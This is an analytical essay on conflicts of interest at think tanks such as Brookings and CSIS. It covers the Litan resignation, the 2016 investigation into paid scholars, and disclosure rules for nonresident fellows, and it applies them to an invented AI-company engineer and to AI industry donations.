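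Litan testified about the study to a Senate committee that July. His written testimony listed his Brookings position among his titles and disclosed that the Capital Group had supported the work. According to The Hill's *Ousted Brookings economist lashes back at Warren*, he didn't mention Brookings when he spoke, and the study mentioned it only in a footnote about his background.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supported the rule, sent Litan further questions after the hearing. According to her office's *Senator Warren Sends Letters to Brookings, Labor Dept* (2015), Litan replied that the Capital Group had paid for the whole study. Economists Incorporated received $85,000, of which $38,800 went to Litan. The Capital Group had also given "feedback on our initial outline and some editorial comments". On 29 September Warren wrote to Brookings to question the study's independence, and Litan resigned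 the same day.

Strobe Talbott, then president of Brookings, denied that the resignation had anything to do with Litan's views or Warren's disagreement with them. In *Letter to The Wall Street Journal*, Talbott (2015) explained that Brookings had introduced a rule earlier that year against nonresidents using their titles when they testified to Congress. The rule was in Litan's annual letter of appointment, which he had signed and returned a month before the hearing. Talbott also objected that Litan had disclosed corporate "support" without making clear that he was a paid consultant, but did not accuse him of deliberately hiding anything.

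Litan said he had done nothing wrong, stood by the report, and had not let the Capital Group dictate its contents. In his view, Warren had attacked the messenger. He also told The Hill that Brookings had raised the title rule with him after the hearing, but that the tone of the conversations "changed completely" only when Warren's letter arrived. Litan did break a rule he had signed, but Brookings might well have only warned him if a senator had not complained.

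Five Democratic economists, including the study's co-author, Singer, defended him in a letter described in The Hill's *Dem economists attack Elizabeth Warren over Brookings firing*. They argued that Litan had been open about the funding from the day he testified, and that critics should rebut the paper instead of attacking its sponsor. They called the title rule "an incidental bureaucratic issue". They had a good point about the sponsor's name, which any senator could read. But "supported by" could equally describe a research grant without conditions, and the payments and the comments on the outline came out only because Warren asked.

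### The 2016 investigation

The following year GBH and The New York Times published their investigation of 75 think tanks, based partly on emails obtained by the New England Center for Investigative Reporting. The reporters compared scholars' think tank work with lobbying registrations, tax records, regulatory filings and emails released under open records laws. They found dozens of scholars who were paid by companies to help shape government policy while doing think tank research on related subjects. Because the reporters were looking for cases, their findings can't show what share of think tank scholars had such conflicts.

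In late 2015, at least 70 of the unpaid senior advisers and associates listed on CSIS's website also worked as consultants. Another seven people had been registered corporate lobbyists while holding such titles during the previous five years. Dual roles were therefore common at CSIS, but consulting is an ordinary job for a former official, so the figure of 70 doesn't measure how many people abused them.

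A more serious case involved Stewart Verdery, a CSIS senior associate and former homeland security official who ran a lobbying firm. In December 2015 he hosted a CSIS panel on a programme that lets American officers check passports at foreign airports, and spoke in favour of the programme. One of the speakers was the head of Toronto's airport authority, which had paid Verdery's firm $130,000 that year to lobby on the subject. Verdery mentioned his firm but did not say that the authority was a client. He told reporters that hosting clients at think tank events was "fairly typical". CSIS disagreed, saying the event "did not meet our standards of transparency and integrity" and was a lapse in its oversight. By the time the investigation came out, CSIS no longer listed him.

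Others defended the practice. The American Enterprise Institute saw no conflict in a scholar also consulting for telecoms companies, and said it encouraged its scholars to work with experts from all sectors. Singer thought it was enough for scholars to disclose to the audience "what team you are on". Representative Greg Walden was not troubled by witnesses with paying clients, because he thought everyone has a point of view and some people are paid for theirs.

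Brookings gave the longest reply. Talbott (2016), in *New York Times Allegations and Response*, accused the reporters of making up their minds in advance and presenting rare mistakes as normal practice. One dispute concerned Kofi Bonner, whose employer, Lennar, was a Brookings donor. Talbott said that Bonner was well qualified and had spoken at only one Brookings event, and that the reporters had not shown that he used the post to promote Lennar. Brookings nevertheless let the one-year appointment lapse because of how it might look. Talbott also complained that the Times had wrongly called Bonner a "senior fellow", a title for full-time scholars. The reporters had spent seven months on the subject and still left out the word "nonresident", so a busy congressional aide could easily do the same.

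### What Brookings requires now

Talbott conceded that nonresidents with other paid work were "a particular challenge" for Brookings's independence, and Brookings wrote new rules for them in late 2015. GBH dated the testimony rule to that December, but Talbott wrote in his letter that it predated Litan's July hearing. Brookings may have put the rule in appointment letters before adding it to its general rules. The table compares the 2016 one-page summary for nonresidents with the full policy that Brookings revised in July 2025.

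| Subject | 2016 summary | July 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony to Congress | Witness must use primary affiliation | No specific rule |
| Brookings title on outside work | Not allowed on consulting-related writing, or outside the scholar's expertise | Allowed for identification, with a disclaimer; other uses need approval |
| Public biography | Must include consulting, with updates "in real time" | Must include relevant activities that need approval under section 4.3 |
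| Disclosure forms | None mentioned | One each year, and one with each piece submitted for publication |

Nonresidents have more paperwork under the newer policy, but it is vaguer about testimony. The vagueness may not matter in practice, since appointment letters can still contain the old rule, as Litan's did.

It is also harder to work out which parts apply to nonresidents. Section 3.2 covers everyone and requires written approval from a vice president and the general counsel's office for any outside activity that could present a conflict. Section 4.3 gives a more detailed list of activities that need advance approval, including board seats, paid consulting related to a person's Brookings work, and related activities that pay more than $15,000. But it names only employees and resident affiliates. So does section 3.3, which restricts a person's financial interests in organisations that fund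 their Brookings work.

This leaves it unclear what nonresidents have to tell the public. Section 4.2.D requires all affiliates to list relevant outside activities on their Brookings web pages if those activities need approval under section 4.3. Nonresidents could reasonably read section 4.3 as not applying to them, which would leave them with nothing to post. But it could also reasonably be read as covering them, on the grounds that it includes everything in section 3.2, which does apply to them. Section 4.2.D also says that affiliates "should" disclose an activity in any Brookings publication to which it is directly relevant. This probably covers most serious cases, though "should" is weaker than the "required" used elsewhere in the section.

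### Other think tanks and Congress

Brookings' policy is public, but CSIS's *Ethics & Accountability* page only mentions "strict conflict-of-interest policies" for staff and affiliates without setting them out. According to CSIS's *Financial Information*, CSIS also names a project's funders on its publication and event pages, so readers could see who sponsored a report but not necessarily who employs its author. CNAS publishes guidelines on editorial independence, donors and political campaigns, but none covers an adjunct's outside job or shares. RAND's adjuncts are staff, so its rules for employees probably apply to them. Anyone considering a title at CSIS, CNAS or RAND should ask for the conflict-of-interest policy along with the letter of appointment or contract.

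The House has its own disclosure rules for witnesses, known as "Truth in Testimony", which it expanded in January 2021, according to the Quincy Institute's *Restoring Trust in the Think Tank Sector*. Witnesses must report grants from foreign sources over the previous 24 months and disclose whether they are a fiduciary of any organisation with an interest in the subject of the hearing. These disclosures must be public 24 hours before the witness speaks. A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act in an organisation's interests, such as a company director, so the requirement may not cover an ordinary employee who owns shares. The rules also don't bind Senate committees, such as the one that heard Litan.

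### An invented example

Ada Novak is an imaginary engineer at Fernhill, an imaginary AI developer. She owns $600,000 of Fernhill shares, far less than 1% of the company, and is a nonresident fellow at Brookings. Congress is considering a bill that would require a licence to train the most powerful AI models, and she wants to write about it for the Brookings website.

Her job could clearly present a conflict, so she needs written approval for it under section 3.2, and she also reports it on her annual form. Brookings counts employment, outside pay and ownership of more than 5% of a company as "material interests", so her job qualifies but her shares don't. Owning shares may not count as an "outside activity" for the annual form either. Yet the bill could change the shares' value by more than she earns in a year. Brookings' general definition of a conflict is broad enough to include them,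 and she would be wise to report them without being asked.

She fills in another form when she submits the article. Brookings can then publish it with a disclosure, ask her to write about something else, or turn it down. So far, only Brookings knows about her interests.

A good note to readers would disclose that the author works for and owns shares in Fernhill, which would need a licence under the bill. Brookings' policy seems to call for disclosing the job but doesn't clearly require disclosing the shares. Even with all of this disclosed, readers wouldn't know whether she would gain or lose from the bill, because licensing might cost Fernhill a lot of money or protect it from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply.

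Suppose a newspaper then asks her for a shorter version. Brookings lets her identify herself by her title and expects a disclaimer that the views are her own. If an editor cuts the author line to "nonresident fellow at the Brookings Institution", readers won't learn that she works for Fernhill. She can prevent this by insisting that the line name her employer first.

If a House committee invites her to testify, she should appear as a Fernhill engineer, which Brookings' 2016 rules would have required. She is probably not a fiduciary of Fernhill, so the committee might never hear about the shares unless she mentions them.

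### AI company money

The disputes over conflicts of interest in AI that made the news in September 2026 were about funders, not part-time fellows. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that a supposedly independent UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made a similar charge about organisations that warn of harms from AI. Such ties are worth knowing about, but they don't show that a funder changed anyone's conclusions.

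Technology companies with large AI businesses also give directly to think tanks. The table draws on Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026), a later half-year list from Brookings (2026), the undated list on CSIS's *Corporations* page, and the Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026).

| Think tank | Period | Selected donors |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings | July 2024 to June 2025 | Amazon, $500,000–$999,999; Meta, $250,000–$499,999; Microsoft, $100,000–$249,999 |
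| Brookings | July to December 2025 | Amazon and Google.org, $500,000–$999,999 each |
| CSIS | Undated | Amazon, $250,000 or more; Google, Microsoft and Oracle, $100,000–$249,999 each; Meta and NVIDIA, $50,000–$99,999 each |
| Atlantic Council | 2025 | Amazon Web Services, $500,000–$999,999; Google, $250,000–$499,999; Meta and Microsoft, $100,000–$249,999 each |

These companies have many interests besides AI, and the lists don't show what most of the money was for. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear on Brookings' full-year list or the CSIS list. Their absence from the Brookings list is fairly good evidence that they gave Brookings nothing in that period, because it doesn't let companies donate anonymously.

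Both companies do support policy organisations elsewhere. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, lists Anthropic among donors of more than $10,000 on its *our supporters* page, and the Reagan Foundation lists both companies as members of its defence policy centre. In August 2026 OpenAI announced $1 million in grants, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models, for 14 projects on the economic and social effects of AI. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) lists the American Enterprise Institute, the Progressive Policy Institute and the Tax Foundation among the recipients. The cash averages about $71,000 a project, a little less than the Capital Group paid for a single study. However, these are grants to institutions across the political spectrum, not fees for a consultant's report on one rule.

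The sums are small compared with what AI developers spend on lobbying. Anthropic alone spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026 on issues that included export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Think tanks publish on both subjects, so a developer's employee who writes about them as a fellow has an interest to declare.

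Donations and fellowships become harder to separate when a think tank's donor also employs one of its fellows, as Lennar did at Brookings. CNAS offers corporate partners access to its experts and a chance to take part in some research projects, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. CNAS keeps editorial control over work that donors fund. But if a partner's employee became an adjunct, readers would need to know about both relationships to judge that person's work.

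### Disclosure, recusal and bans

Disclosure is the least burdensome rule, and it lets a think tank keep people who know how the technology works. The Urban Institute took this approach when it began requiring scholars with outside jobs to describe them in their writing. But disclosures are often vague and easily get lost. In December 2014 Litan and Singer published a brief that estimated new internet regulation would cost $15 billion in fees, a figure they later cut to $11 billion. They named their consulting firm but not its clients, which included AT&T and Verizon. A cable industry group then built an advertising campaign on the study. "In the public discourse, the disclaimers often do get dropped," Litan told reporters. A disclosure in the author line is less likely to be dropped than one in a footnote.

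The Peterson Institute for International Economics went much further. It banned its scholars from holding outside jobs directly related to the subjects they wrote about, and parted with three who had them. Its president, Adam Posen, stressed that they had done nothing wrong but thought nobody would take the institute's studies seriously if it didn't look impartial.

That rule is reasonable for resident scholars, who have a salary to live on. Applying it to nonresidents in AI policy would exclude most people with current industry experience, since their outside job is the reason a think tank wants them. An engineer could still explain a technical point in an interview, comment on a draft or testify under the company's name without a think tank title. The think tank would mainly lose longer collaborations, in which an outsider spends months on a problem with its staff.

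Recusal is a compromise, but it has to be narrow. Almost any AI law affects AI developers, so an employee of one who avoided every subject that affected the company would have almost nothing to write about. A think tank could let the employee explain how safety tests work and ask a resident scholar to write the recommendations on a bill requiring those tests. The employee should also stay out of decisions about grants from the company, as Brookings' policy requires unless its officers approve an exception.

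A prominent disclosure and a few recusals of this kind should be enough for most fellows, but not for lobbyists, whose clients pay them to win. A think tank loses little expertise by barring lobbyists from writing or hosting events under its name on their clients' business. Under such a rule, Verdery could still have argued for the airport programme as a lobbyist.
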